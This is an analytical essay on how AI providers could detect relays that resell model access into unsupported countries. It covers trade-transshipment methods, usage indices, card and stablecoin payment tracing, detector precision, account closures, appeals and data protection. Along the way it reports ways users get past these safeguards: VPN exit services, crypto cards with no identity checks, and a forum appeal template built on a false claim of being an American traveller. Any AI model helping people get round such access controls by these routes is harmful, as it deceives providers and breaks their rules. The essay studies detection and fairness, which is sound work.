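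Forwarding users' IP addresses helps more with country rules. Exodus, which makes digital currency wallets, gave users access to outside exchanges through its software and forwarded their IP addresses to those exchanges. When one exchange began to block Iran in 2018, it could use the forwarded addresses to refuse Iranian users of the wallet. The arrangement failed because Exodus's support staff advised some of these users to hide their location.

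OFAC (2025) penalised Exodus, not the exchange. Exodus settled for $3,103,360 over 254 occasions when it had helped users in Iran, 12 of which OFAC judged egregious. Its terms of use had prohibited anyone in an embargoed country from using the wallet all along, but for much of the period Exodus had no practical way to enforce them and had not trained its staff on them. It later strengthened the sanctions clauses in its contracts with exchanges.

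A provider that relies on its partners' terms of use has the same weakness. A clause that forbids service to unsupported regions is much more effective if the contract also requires the partner to check, to keep records for a set period and to let the provider test the checks. The provider can test a partner's app by visiting it from an unsupported region, as TradeStation should have done with its own service.

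The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea* reports that Anthropic's ownership rule applies to more than its direct customers. In practice, Anthropic has to depend on cloud companies to enforce the rule among their own customers, since they hold the registration documents and the bills. Cloud companies have reasons to cooperate, including the new Commerce rule, which already gives them cause to trace large customers' parent companies. But they also earn money from the traffic, so a cloud company that finds a reseller among its customers loses revenue, while most of the benefit goes to the company whose model was being resold.

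## Unusual usage and payment flows between countries

Even when cloud companies and aggregators don't say who their customers are, a provider can add up how much each country uses and pays. Economists use similar trade totals to find transshipment, the practice of sending goods through a third country to hide where they end up. One shipment of German machine parts to Kyrgyzstan looks ordinary, but a fivefold rise in such shipments just after Germany stops selling the parts to Russia suggests that some are going on to Russia.

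### How analysts find rerouted goods

Every sale across a border should leave two records, one where the goods leave and one where they arrive, and comparing them is called mirror analysis. The records never match exactly, because import values usually include freight and insurance, goods shipped in December may arrive in January, and two customs offices may classify the same machine differently. Analysts therefore look for unusually large gaps. Suppose the exporting country records €100 million of goods on a route where freight normally adds 6 per cent. The importing country should record about €106 million. If it records €50 million, more than half of the goods never officially arrived.

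Another approach compares trade with what the size of two economies would predict. The usual formula, known as the gravity model, is:

expected trade = G × (economy A × economy B) / distance

Analysts estimate the constant G from many pairs of countries, and most versions of the formula add factors such as income per head and a shared language. The remainder is whatever the formula doesn't explain. A large remainder can mean transshipment, but a single oil refinery can also produce one.

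Analysts can also look for a jump in exports after a sanction takes effect, using goods that the sanction doesn't cover as a control. Suppose exports of sanctioned goods to a neighbour of the sanctioned country triple, while exports of other goods to the same neighbour rise by half. General growth accounts for a factor of 1.5, so exports of sanctioned goods are 3 / 1.5, or twice, the expected level.

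### Western goods on their way to Russia

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the EU and its allies banned the export of many goods to Russia. *The Eurasian roundabout* (Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov, 2023) looked for signs of these goods in trade with Armenia, Kazakhstan and the Kyrgyz Republic. These countries belong to a customs union with Russia, and goods cross its internal borders with few checks.

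The three economists, who worked at the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development (EBRD), used monthly exports between pairs of countries from January 2017 to December 2022, covering 62 months before the sanctions of March 2022 and ten months from then on. They took the figures from exporting countries, a sensible choice because Russia stopped publishing detailed trade statistics in 2022. The data are split into 5,369 product lines by the six-digit codes that customs offices use worldwide, which are detailed enough to separate most sanctioned goods from similar ones that are still legal to sell.

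Direct EU exports to Russia fell sharply after March 2022, while EU exports to the three neighbours rose. GTR's *Figures reveal likely Russia sanctions evasion hubs* reports that exports from Georgia, which lies on the land route to Russia from Armenia and Turkey, also rose sharply, including goods that Georgia recorded as re-exports. It quotes the study's conclusion that a substantial part of the additional exports may have gone on to Russian buyers, "not necessarily with the knowledge of the western exporter".

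The bank was more cautious about the scale. Usov writes in *EBRD analyses trade flows between Russia, Caucasus and Central Asia* that the rerouting may serve to get around sanctions but is limited. Much of the extra trade could end up in Russia and still replace only a little of what Russia had lost. The effect also varied by product. Javorcik (2023) wrote that the new trade more than made up for the fall in computer exports.

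Javorcik also noticed growth in goods that resemble sanctioned ones. Industrial X-ray machines are sanctioned but dental ones are not, so a seller can relabel an industrial machine as a dental one. European exports of pumps and compressors to Central Asia rose substantially, and only some of those products are sanctioned. Relabelling weakens the comparison between sanctioned and unsanctioned goods because some sanctioned trade is counted in the unsanctioned control group.

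*Lost in transit, and other ways of working around trade sanctions*, a later paper by the same economists, adds a mirror comparison, which checks the exports one country records against the imports its trading partner records. Goods bound for Central Asia often cross Russia, and some never arrive, so the country of origin records an export but the destination records no import. Rising exports to one of Russia's neighbours can therefore include both goods that arrive and are resold to Russia and goods that never leave Russia.

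The economists describe their evidence as suggestive, and part of the rise probably has innocent causes. Firms and workers moved from Russia to Armenia and Kazakhstan in 2022, which raised demand there. Some Central Asian buyers also had to order Western goods directly after their distributors in Russia lost supply. But the trade has lasted. The Caspian Post's *The Central Asian Corridor Powering Russia’s Wartime Trade* cites a report that flows from Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan to Russia rose again in 2025 for some goods on the Common High Priority List, a Western list of items useful for weapons.

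### The official red flags

Trade statistics show which routes deserve attention, but a bank or exporter has to decide about one customer at a time, so US agencies publish lists of warning signs. The Commerce Department has an older list for exporters in its guidance on knowing one's customer. In May 2023, the department and the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury unit that receives banks' suspicious-activity reports, issued a joint alert that added signs specific to Russia. Several of these use the date of the invasion as a dividing line, as economists do when they look for a jump in trade.

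The middle column below translates some of these signs to model access, which neither list covers.

| Warning sign in trade | Counterpart for an AI provider | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The buyer won't say who will use the goods, or for what | A company won't say whether it passes access on | A confidentiality agreement with its clients |
| The goods don't fit the buyer's business | A furniture importer sends huge amounts of code in unrelated projects | It has started a software business |
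| The buyer is in a country outside the sanctions coalition, trades in high-priority goods and was founded after 24 February 2022 | A company registered just after Anthropic's ownership rule of September 2025 starts with very heavy use | It is a genuine startup |
| An existing customer's orders for high-priority goods rise sharply after that date | An account's use leaps in the week after the provider closes a relay's other accounts | It has launched a product |
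| One foreign bank account makes small payments to many suppliers of similar goods | One card buys small amounts of access from several AI providers | A developer is comparing models |
| The final destination is a freight forwarder | All requests come from a hosting company | Most API customers run their programs there |

The last row shows that a sign useful to exporters may not help AI providers. An exporter has good reason to ask where machine tools are going when the buyer is a freight forwarder, which has no use for them, but API keys are normally used from rented servers. Signs that depend on a date carry over best, because the provider knows exactly when it changed a rule or closed a group of accounts.

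FinCEN warns that no single sign proves wrongdoing. The Commerce Department tells exporters not to "self-blind" by discouraging customers from giving them information that might be awkward. An exporter that sees a warning sign should ask questions and hold the sale until it has an answer. An AI provider can keep serving the account while it waits for an answer, and would lose only a few days of usage if the answer turned out to be bad.

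### How much use to expect from a country

To apply the gravity method to a model, a provider needs an estimate of how much each country ought to use. Anthropic publishes something close to this. Anthropic introduced its AI Usage Index in September 2025 to compare each country's share of Claude use with its share of working-age people:

index = share of Claude use / share of working-age population

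An index of 1 means that a country's share of Claude use equals its share of the working-age population. For example, a country with 0.05 per cent of the working-age population and 0.23 per cent of the use has an index of 0.23 / 0.05, or 4.6. Those shares are illustrative, but Singapore's index in the first edition was 4.6. Canada's was 2.9, Indonesia's 0.36, India's 0.27 and Nigeria's 0.2.

Judging by these numbers, population alone is a poor predictor of use. Anthropic found that the index rises strongly with income, so a better estimate would include income. For example, if use per person rises by about 0.7 per cent for each extra 1 per cent of income per head, a country eight times as rich as one with an index of 1 would have an expected index of 8^0.7, or about 4.3. An actual index of 4.6 would then be only 7 per cent above the expected index.

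The answer depends a lot on how one measures income. Singapore's economic output per head includes profits that foreign companies book there, so it exaggerates what residents earn. If the same country were five times as rich instead of eight, its expected index would be 5^0.7, or about 3.1, and actual use would be 49 per cent above it. Even that gap might be unremarkable, because countries also differ in language, schooling and the number of programmers. An analyst has to know how much other countries typically differ from the formula's prediction before calling one unusual.

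### Singapore's high ranking

Singapore no longer has the lead in Claude use per person that Qian, writing in ChinaTalk, took as an indirect sign of the relay trade. Anthropic's index, last updated on 26 June 2026, ranked Australia first, with more than six times the use its population would predict (Tarre, 2026, *Australia tops Claude usage per capita, Anthropic says*). By September, Singapore was reported as second of 121 countries (Ang, 2026, *Anthropic will open its Singapore office in October*).

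Singapore was already near the top in the 2025 edition, where the top five were Israel, Singapore, Australia, New Zealand and South Korea. These are all rich countries with many office workers, and New Zealand ranked high without being a suspected relay hub. Singapore's income and mix of jobs would put it near the top even without the relay trade.

Regional headquarters are another likely cause. Many multinationals run their Asian business from Singapore, and some may route traffic from all their staff in the region through their networks there. An employee in Jakarta then counts as a user in Singapore but not as part of its population. The same is true of people who commute from Malaysia every day.

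Some of the use attributed to headquarters in Singapore may come from Chinese groups such as Ant Group, which also have offices there. Their use would be indistinguishable from a Swiss bank's in the country total. Since Anthropic's ownership rule took effect, some use in Singapore that was once permitted breaks its rules, even though the users have not moved.

People in China who use a VPN or an "airport" service could also raise the figure, since such traffic often exits through Singapore. Whether this affects the index depends on how Anthropic treats addresses belonging to VPNs and hosting companies. Excluding them would also remove much of the relay trade from the count.

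The choice of product matters even more. The first edition measured use of Claude.ai, the chat service. The June 2026 report groups chat with Cowork, an Anthropic product for longer tasks, and reports API traffic separately. Relays mostly sell access for coding tools, so an index based on chat would miss most of their traffic and is weak evidence about the relay trade, whether it is high or low. Anthropic could calculate a separate index for Claude Code, which would suit this purpose much better.

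None of this rules out a sizeable amount of relayed use. As much as a third of Singapore's use could be unexplained on the lower of the two income estimates, and about 7 per cent on the higher one. Outsiders can't narrow this range because the usage numbers are Anthropic's own (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic opens a Singapore office and signs an AI safety MOU*).

### When a rule tightens

Comparing a country's use before and after a given date should work better than comparing levels of use between countries, because a country's income and its number of programmers change little in a few weeks. Suppose a provider closes thousands of accounts that connect through Japan, and use in Singapore then grows by 60 per cent while use in similar countries grows by 50 per cent. Use in Singapore is then about 7 per cent higher (1.6 / 1.5 ≈ 1.07) than if it had grown at the same rate as in the similar countries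 (these figures are also invented). The provider can make the comparison more precise by measuring use of the products that relays sell most, such as coding access to the most expensive models, with ordinary chat as the control.

A rise in a country's usage index after a new rule doesn't necessarily mean that relays have moved there. Australia's index rose from 4.1 in February 2026, when it ranked seventh, to more than 6 in the June edition, and Anthropic began its identity checks in April. But Anthropic also changed its method between the two editions, from seven-day samples to continuous sampling of conversations. A new model or a large corporate contract can also shift a country's figure at the same time as a rule takes effect.

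Holidays offer a cleaner test because their dates are set independently of the relay trade. Use of Claude follows the calendar of the place where people live. In the June 2026 report, the personal share of conversations rose from about 35 per cent on weekdays to just under 50 per cent at weekends, and conversations about tax were eight times as common on the day before the US tax deadline as on an average day in May.

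Singapore keeps the same time as Beijing, so the time of day doesn't help show whether use recorded in Singapore comes from China. Holidays can help, because China has about a week off in early October, when Singapore is at work. If 10 per cent of the use recorded in Singapore really came from China and that use halved during the holiday, Singapore's total would fall by 5 per cent compared with similar countries. A provider could repeat the test every year and at Chinese holidays of other lengths. Some of the fall would come from Singaporean firms whose Chinese clients were away, so the result would be an upper limit on the relayed share.

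### From a country to an account

A provider can't judge any particular customer from a country's total. Suppose that a third of a country's use is relayed, which is the worst case for Singapore in the example above, and that an account in a relay's pool uses ten times as much as an ordinary one. Only one account in 21 would then belong to a pool. A provider that closed accounts there based on the total alone would close 20 legitimate accounts for every pool account. If it blocked the whole country, it would also lose two thirds of the revenue it earns there, and the relays would reopen elsewhere within days.

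The figure helps a provider decide where to investigate. The provider could buy more test access from relays that advertise servers in Singapore, or have its staff review more of the companies that registered there after September 2025. Any finding about a particular relay or company needs evidence beyond this figure.

This works only in small countries. If relays carrying 0.05 per cent of the world's Claude use all connect from the country in the earlier example, its share rises from 0.23 to 0.28 per cent and its index from 4.6 to 5.6, which an analyst would notice. If they connect from a country with a quarter of the world's use and an index of 5, that index rises only to 5.01. Relays on rented American servers, like the 304 that Team Cymru examined, would not stand out in American totals.

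The biggest difference from trade is that nobody records what arrives at the other end. If a lorry leaves Germany and Kyrgyz customs doesn't register it, the gap between the two countries' records is the evidence. An AI provider records the answer it sent to a server in Singapore, but nobody in Shanghai records the answers that arrive there, so the provider has nothing to compare its record with. Team Cymru's traffic data came closest to a second record, but it measured bytes rather than answers from any particular model.

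A provider also sees only its own exports, so a fall in its figures for a country may mean the traffic has moved to a competitor.

### Cards from one country, use in another

Providers can also compare payments between countries. The first digits of a card number identify the bank that issued it, and therefore usually a country, so a provider can count how often cards from each country pay for accounts in each country. Most cards will come from the same country as the account. For example, if cards from one small foreign issuer normally pay for 2 per cent of a country's subscriptions and the share climbs to 9 per cent within a month, an account merchant may have found a convenient source of cards. A popular online bank may also have just opened in that country and be issuing all its cards from its home country.

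Cards that draw on cryptocurrency make it harder to infer a customer's country from a payment. China Money Network's *The Interplay Between AI, Crypto, and Illicit Transactions Revealed* (2026) summarises an investigation by The Economist into cards that spend a customer's stablecoins, digital currencies tied to an ordinary one such as the dollar. Some issuers asked for no identity documents or barely checked them, and a few advertised this. People in China use such cards to pay for Claude and ChatGPT. The provider sees a Visa or Mastercard payment from the country where the issuer is licensed, whatever country the cardholder is in.

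The investigation also reports a new accusation by Anthropic, made in September 2026, that Alibaba accessed Claude 151 million times through a pool of 5,000 accounts, or about 30,000 times per account, and paid for some of the accounts with virtual cards. Some card issuers cap payments to particular merchants, so a provider could ask card networks or issuers to limit how many AI subscriptions one customer's cards can buy.

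### Cryptocurrency payments to relays

On 10 November 2026, the tracing company Chainalysis published *How Chinese AI Proxy Services Gain Access to U.S. Models*, the first attempt to measure how the relays' customers pay. The company surveyed 100 services and found that 40 accepted cryptocurrency, mostly stablecoins. Nobody has a complete list of relays from which to draw a random sample, but if the 100 were one, the true share would probably lie between 30 and 50 per cent.

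The figure is the share of services that accept cryptocurrency, not the share of payments made with it. A Taiwanese report on the study, 方 (2026), *中國AI黑市繞道串接美頂級模型 四成交易用加密幣洗錢付款*, wrongly says in its headline that 40 per cent of transactions use cryptocurrency, though the article gives the figure correctly. A relay could accept stablecoins and still receive nearly all its money through Alipay, which is easier for most people in China. Chainalysis also presents the trade as a way around US export controls, but the country restrictions that relays break are mostly set by the providers themselves.

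Chainalysis also found that payments from suspected Chinese-linked wallets rose above normal levels in the days after American companies released new models. A wallet holds the keys to one or more addresses on a blockchain, a public ledger that records every transfer between addresses. The ledger doesn't record names, so analysts have to decide which addresses belong to Chinese customers before they can draw conclusions about those customers.

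Chainalysis generally separates addresses it can attribute using documented evidence from those it only suspects because of patterns on the ledger, with a level of confidence attached, according to its *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report* (2025). The wallets in the AI study are in the suspected group. Typical patterns would be regular dealings with exchanges or brokers that serve mainly Chinese customers. A Chinese student in Toronto could easily have the same pattern, and someone in Shanghai who buys stablecoins through a foreign exchange might not.

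Even correct labels would not explain the rise, and Chainalysis says its data can't confirm the cause. New models attract buyers everywhere, so the natural control is payments to the same relays from wallets with no Chinese link. If those rose just as much, the finding would be evidence of a general launch effect, not one specific to China. The result could also depend heavily on which normal days are used for comparison. If there were 30 launches a year and each counted for five days without overlapping, 150 days would fall "after a launch". The payment data records money reaching a relay but not what the customer asked for, so it can't be used to distinguish a programmer from a laboratory engaged in distillation.

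Tracing could nevertheless supply part of the missing record at the other end. Suppose a relay collects stablecoins from its customers and uses the same money to load payment cards:

1. The ledger shows transfers from the customers' wallets to the relay's wallet.
2. It then shows a transfer from the relay's wallet to a card issuer.
3. The issuer knows which cards it loaded with that money.
4. The provider knows which accounts those cards paid for.

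Neither the provider nor the tracing company can trace the full chain without the issuer, which may have to wait for a police request. 方 adds that many payments pass through escrow services and outside processors, which mix many customers' money before it reaches the relay. Chainalysis replies that investigators can still use the public ledger to find the hubs that connect relays, customers and processors.

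Chainalysis has a commercial interest in that answer, since AI providers would be a new kind of customer. ICIJ, a network of investigative journalists, describes Chainalysis and its competitors as suppliers of tools that identify who owns wallet addresses. A provider could test the product before buying it by purchasing access from several relays with stablecoins, keeping the relays' wallet addresses to itself, and checking how many Chainalysis had already labelled as relays.

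## Deciding whom to act against

Country totals and most other signals help a provider choose where to look, but it must eventually decide whether to act against a particular account. It can combine the signals into a score, have staff review accounts that score above a threshold, choose a response and consider any objection from the customer.

### The base rate

Suppose a provider has 10 million accounts, of which 50,000 serve relays, a base rate of 0.5 per cent. Its detector flags 90 per cent of the relay accounts and wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of the others. These numbers are illustrative, though Anthropic attributed about 24,000 accounts to campaigns by just three laboratories.

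correct flags = 50,000 × 0.9 = 45,000

wrong flags = 9,950,000 × 0.005 = 49,750

precision = 45,000 / (45,000 + 49,750) ≈ 47 per cent

A provider that closed every flagged account would close more legitimate accounts than relay accounts. If there were only 5,000 relay accounts, about 8 per cent of the accounts the same detector flagged would be relay accounts.

Suppose the provider runs a second, independent check on the flagged accounts. It confirms 80 per cent of the relay accounts and wrongly identifies 2 per cent of the others as relays.

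| Stage | Relay accounts | Other accounts | Share that serve relays |
|---|---|---|---|
| All accounts | 50,000 | 9,950,000 | 0.5% |
| Flagged by the first check | 45,000 | 49,750 | 47% |
| Confirmed by the second | 36,000 | 995 | 97% |

Precision is now high, but 14,000 relay accounts have escaped.

The result also depends on the two checks being independent, meaning that a legitimate customer wrongly flagged by the first is no more likely than other legitimate customers to fail the second. Counting sessions and counting languages are not independent checks, because a company gateway can fail both. If gateways cause half of the 49,750 wrong flags and the second check wrongly confirms 60 per cent of those gateway flags, about 15,400 legitimate accounts remain flagged instead of 995, and precision falls to 70 per cent.

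It is better to combine checks that fail for different reasons. A gateway's session counts may make it look like a pool, but its traffic won't normally contain the random string from a test purchase at a relay.

### Setting the threshold

The provider can combine checks by multiplying odds, as it does when linking accounts. In the example, the odds that an account serves a relay start at 1 to 199. The first check multiplies them by 0.9 / 0.005, or 180, and the second by 0.8 / 0.02, or 40. The resulting odds are about 36 to 1.

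How high the odds should be depends on what the provider plans to do. Let *B* be the benefit of a measure when the account does serve a relay, and *C* the harm when it doesn't. The measure is worthwhile if:

probability that the account serves a relay > C / (B + C)

If closing a legitimate account does 20 times as much harm as closing a relay account does good, closure is justified only when the probability that the account is a relay exceeds 20/21, or about 95 per cent. If requesting a selfie from a legitimate user does a tenth as much harm as requesting one from a relay account does good, the threshold is 0.1/1.1, or about 9 per cent. The same score can therefore be high enough to justify an identity check but too low to justify closing the account.

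The provider should apply the threshold to each account's own probability. The 97 per cent in the example is an average, and some accounts in that group will have much lower probabilities than others.

Before judging accounts, a provider needs to convert error rates per request into error rates per account. The distillation classifiers that Anthropic described in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) wrongly flag fewer than 0.1 per cent of requests, according to 钛媒体's *Claude封号简史*, a Chinese history of Claude suspensions. If the rate were exactly 0.1 per cent and errors were independent, a developer who sends 1,000 requests would have a 63 per cent chance of at least one wrong flag and about a 0.06 per cent chance of six or more. A single flag is therefore poor grounds for closing an account. Errors probably aren't independent, though, because a developer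 whose normal work resembles distillation will trigger the classifier repeatedly.

The provider's revenue also affects the decision. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026) reports on the company's filing for its stock market listing. Anthropic had $33.2 billion in revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and between $1.7 billion and $2.3 billion of it came from customers it found had broken its usage policies or commercial terms. These figures cover every kind of violation. Anthropic warned investors that stricter enforcement could affect growth, which gives it a reason to set the threshold high for customers who pay full price. That reason may not apply to a subscription split among 20 people, which may cost more to serve than it earns.

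### What banks do with false alerts

Banks have accepted low precision in their alerts for decades. In 2018 the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large American banks, published a survey of 19 institutions. Those institutions reviewed about 16 million alerts in 2017 and filed about 640,000 suspicious-activity reports, or one for every 25 alerts. Among the banks that kept track, a median of 4 per cent of reports led to an inquiry from law enforcement. If that share held for all the reports, about one alert in 625 led to an inquiry.

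These figures are only a rough guide to error. One report can rest on several alerts, and investigators can use a report without contacting the bank. The institute also campaigns for lighter reporting rules, so it has an interest in showing how much of the work is wasted.

By this standard, a detector with 47 per cent precision is excellent. But a bank's alert starts a review that the customer usually never hears about, so a false alert mostly wastes an analyst's time. If an AI provider closes accounts automatically, a false alert cuts off a legitimate customer. Reviewing the example's 94,750 flagged accounts at 15 minutes each would take about 23,700 hours, or a year's work for 12 people. Running the second check first would cut that to fewer than five people.

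Banks reduce the number of useless alerts in several ways:

- They set separate thresholds for different kinds of customer, since large cash deposits are normal for a restaurant and odd for a law firm.
- They review a sample of cases just below the threshold to see what it misses.
- They record the explanation for an alert, so that the same harmless pattern doesn't trigger a new review every month.
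- They use machine learning to rank alerts. Google said in 2023 that its system had helped HSBC find two to four times as much suspicious activity with 60 per cent fewer alerts, though Google sells the system.

The first and third methods suit AI providers well. Once a company has shown that it runs a gateway for its own staff, it should not have to explain this again each time its session count rises. The provider should still recheck occasionally, because a reseller could buy or steal an approved account.

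### Slack and GitHub

Slack, the workplace messaging service, wrongly closed some accounts when it updated its sanctions controls on 19 December 2018. Some of those who complained on Twitter were in Canada and Belgium and said they had only visited Iran, according to Fox Business' *Slack*. The company would not say how many people it had affected.

Slack's *An apology and an update* (2018) confirms that Slack closed some accounts by mistake, but it does not confirm each user's story. Slack said it had relied mainly on IP addresses and held no information about nationality or ethnicity. Two days after the update, it had restored most of those accounts. It also announced that it would still block access from embargoed countries but would no longer close visitors' accounts, so they could use them again when they returned.

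The code-hosting service GitHub restricted accounts in Iran, Syria and Crimea in July 2019. Users there could still reach public projects but lost access to private ones and paid features. Nat Friedman, then chief executive, said that the restrictions were based on location, not nationality, and that GitHub understood the law not to allow advance notice. People who thought GitHub had misjudged their location could appeal with evidence of where they lived. In January 2021 GitHub said it had obtained a US government licence to restore full service in Iran. Many of the blocks that people complained about were therefore correct under the rules of the time, and there appears to be no public count of the mistaken ones.

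### The Claude suspensions of 2026

The evidence for the 2026 waves comes almost entirely from the people affected. Users in China frequently report sudden suspensions, according to *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic's Geolocation Restrictions*. In late June, the columnist who lost a subscription wrote in 虎嗅's *Anthropic偷偷在Claude Code中植入了隐形代码，只为识别中国用户* (2026) that Anthropic had closed nearly every account in China. He gave no count, and his own second account was still working.

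Another wave of closures began around 1 October. The Moscow Times' *Пользователи ИИ от Claude в России пожаловались на блокировку аккаунтов* (2026) reports complaints from users in Russia, including a senior manager at the technology company Yandex and a customer who had paid $200 a month for over a year. In China, online discussion of the closures passed the million mark during the October holiday, according to 新智元's *离谱，Claude半年封杀1140万账号！申诉后仅4.2万翻案* (2026), though that figure measures attention rather than the number of closures. Both countries are unsupported regions, so if these users lived there, the closures applied Anthropic's rules correctly, however abrupt they felt.

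Complaints from people outside Russia are more troubling. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) describes a Russian citizen living in New Zealand on a four-year visa. He said Anthropic closed his paid account as soon as he uploaded his passport for an identity check. Users with Russian documents in Georgia and Armenia described similar experiences. Anthropic's published rules restrict access by country, not citizenship, so closing an account because of the passport alone would contradict them.

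The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that the passport mattered. Anthropic's identity checks are selective, so it may have had other signals against these users, such as earlier logins from Russia. The user in Georgia published a letter saying that automated systems had found many signals and that staff had reviewed them. Some people with Chinese passports say they passed the check, which is evidence against a general ban on citizens of unsupported countries. Anthropic had not commented on the complaints when Meduza published, and Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) notes that it had not confirmed nationality as the cause. People who pass a check rarely post about it, so the complaints can't show how often the checks go wrong.

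### What the appeal figures measure

*System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports that Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026. Figures for earlier periods come from Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) and from the 2025 and January 2026 editions of *System Trust and Reporting*. No AI Lockout, a campaign against account lockouts, quotes Anthropic's appeal numbers for the second half of 2025.

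| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

The totals cover all breaches of Anthropic's policies, and the company gives no separate figure for resale or unsupported regions. A large share could be automated sign-ups that no legitimate user relied on.

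Anthropic's appeal figures don't show how many bans were wrong. Nine in ten appeals failed, which 新智元 takes as a sign that Anthropic would rather punish many innocent people than let one offender go, but the figures don't show how many of the failed appeals came from innocent people. The 42,000 overturned bans are 0.4 per cent of all bans, but only about one banned account in 29 led to an appeal. If the appeals were typical of all bans, about 1.2 million bans would have been wrong. They probably aren't typical, since people with a legitimate account have more reason to appeal.

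Some successful appeals also restore accounts that broke the rules. 钛媒体 describes an appeal template that circulated on a Chinese forum in August 2024, in which the writer claims to be an American travelling in China for work. One user who followed the forum's advice recovered an account he had not used for eight months. Another reportedly succeeded with the single sentence "I use it for coding."

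The same history includes an apparent inconsistency. In January 2025 a paying user lost his account, opened a new one with the same card and connection, and lost that one within a minute. Anthropic then restored the old account with an apology, and he resubscribed with the same card and connection without trouble.

A provider could measure its errors better by having staff re-examine a random sample of closed accounts, including those whose owners never appealed. If 30 closures in a sample of 1,000 turned out to be wrong, the true error rate would probably be between 2 and 4 per cent.

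### Responses short of closure

Since each measure has its own threshold, a provider can start with the mildest and move up as evidence accumulates.

| Response | Cost to a legitimate customer | Effect on a pool |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for verification | A few minutes and a sensitive document, or a lockout if the customer has no accepted one | The operator has to find the person who opened the account |
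| Slow the account down | Delayed work | Buyers get worse service and may leave |
| Limit a feature | Software that relies on the feature stops working | The relay has less to sell |
| Suspend during a review | Work stops, and products built on the model may fail | The relay moves its customers to other accounts |
| Close the account | Lost subscription, settings and possibly income | The relay loses one item of stock |

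Suspension and closure do the most harm to a legitimate customer, but a pool of accounts can keep running through either if the provider acts against one account at a time. For individual subscribers, verification does the most good relative to the harm it causes. A business may find a slowdown worse than a request for documents, particularly if the provider doesn't announce it. An unannounced slowdown has the same fault as secretly altered answers.

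Anthropic already uses several of these steps against distillation. Accounts that keep trying to extract Claude's reasoning face tighter limits and can lose access, as 许 (2026) reports in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*. Since 24 September 2026 the company has also charged for requests that its safeguards block, provided that the safeguard's false-positive rate is below 0.1 per cent. If a developer sends 10,000 requests at five cents each, at most about ten would be wrongly blocked. The charges for those would be about 50 cents of a $500 bill, though losing the answers could matter much more to the developer.

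A provider can also limit a feature for everyone, which avoids having to choose suspects but makes some honest developers rewrite their software. Anthropic no longer lets new API accounts edit the context around Claude's recorded reasoning in its recent models, and on Claude Fable 5.2 the restriction covers all API accounts. Anthropic acknowledges that such edits have legitimate uses.

### Notice and appeal

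A customer can only answer an accusation if the provider says what it is. The letter to the user in Georgia cited the usage policy but not which part he had broken. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* lists three grounds for a ban: repeated breaches of the usage policy, creating an account from an unsupported location, and breaches of the terms of service. A letter could name the ground without revealing how Anthropic detected the breach. For example, a reseller would learn very little from "We believe you live in an unsupported region", but a Russian living in New Zealand would know to send his visa as proof of where he lives.

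A correct closure can also look arbitrary when the provider acts for the wrong reason. 钛媒体 describes a user in mainland China who expected to lose his account because of his location. Anthropic closed it because its system had classified him as under 18.

Anthropic lets banned users log in to appeal, export their data (with some restrictions) and delete the account. Members of an organisation it has put on hold can also request a review, which matters because a hold based on a mistaken link to another account can stop a whole company's work. Anthropic says replies currently take longer than normal, and 钛媒体 reports that some users waited months. A provider that wants to suspend accounts during reviews therefore needs enough reviewers to finish quickly.

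European Union law requires some of this. The Digital Services Act (DSA) requires hosting services to explain why they closed an account over content that breaks the law or their terms. Larger online platforms must also accept free complaints for six months and may not decide them by automated means alone. OpenAI notes that the act requires regular public reports on complaints and automated tools. But Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) says the act covers only some features of Claude.ai. These rules may not cover closures for reselling or for living in a country the provider doesn't serve, because those concern the customer's conduct or location rather than anything the customer posted.

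No AI Lockout argues that ordinary users need a real review, a real reason and a way to regain access, and that public posts sometimes get a platform's attention when private appeals fail. A provider can make appeals less dependent on publicity by assigning them to someone who did not make the first decision and by telling users what evidence would settle the matter. A company might send a description of its gateway, and a traveller might send a ticket or entry stamp.

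### Who bears the errors

An average error rate can hide large differences between groups. In the opening example, suppose 200,000 of the legitimate accounts belong to Chinese speakers in supported countries, and the detector relies partly on language and time zone. If it wrongly flags 10 per cent of these accounts, the overall error rate is still 0.5 per cent, but this group receives 20,000 of the 49,750 wrong flags. That is 40 per cent of the wrong flags for a group with 2 per cent of the legitimate accounts, and each member is about 33 times as likely as other legitimate customers to be wrongly flagged.

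Several methods carry this risk, including name screening and the time zone check behind Claude Code's hidden marker. A rule can also affect some groups more than others without using any personal trait. Slack didn't know its users' nationality, but people with family in Iran are much more likely than others to have connected from there.

Whether to take a customer's country into account is a harder question, because relay accounts are more common in some countries. Suppose they make up 5 per cent of accounts in one country instead of 0.5 per cent. The first detector's precision there would be about 90 per cent, so the provider could lower the threshold and still be right more often than elsewhere. But honest customers there would then be wrongly flagged more often than those elsewhere, because of what other people in their country do. A provider could instead keep the error rate for honest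 customers equal everywhere and spend more on reviews and test purchases in that country.

Appeals can add to the inequality. A customer who writes poor English, or whose country issues documents that the verification service doesn't accept, has less chance of getting a wrongful closure reversed. To find out whether this happens, the provider would have to compare wrongful closures by nationality and language, but it may have chosen not to collect that information.

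## Personal data that detection needs

Nearly every detection method needs personal data, which can leak or be used for another purpose. The table ranks the types of data by how much harm a leak or reuse could cause, starting with the most harmful. The last column gives the main point under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and related rules.

| Data | Use in detection | Harm if it leaks or someone misuses it | Main point in EU law |
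|---|---|---|---|
| Face images | Matching a selfie to a document | Nobody can replace a face | Usually needs explicit consent once software matches faces |
| Identity documents | Confirming who opened an account | Identity fraud, and weeks to get a new document | Keeping a copy is hard to justify if a record of the result would do |
| Prompt text | Mix of projects, templates, test-purchase markers | Exposes illnesses, legal trouble, source code | Often includes health data and facts about other people |
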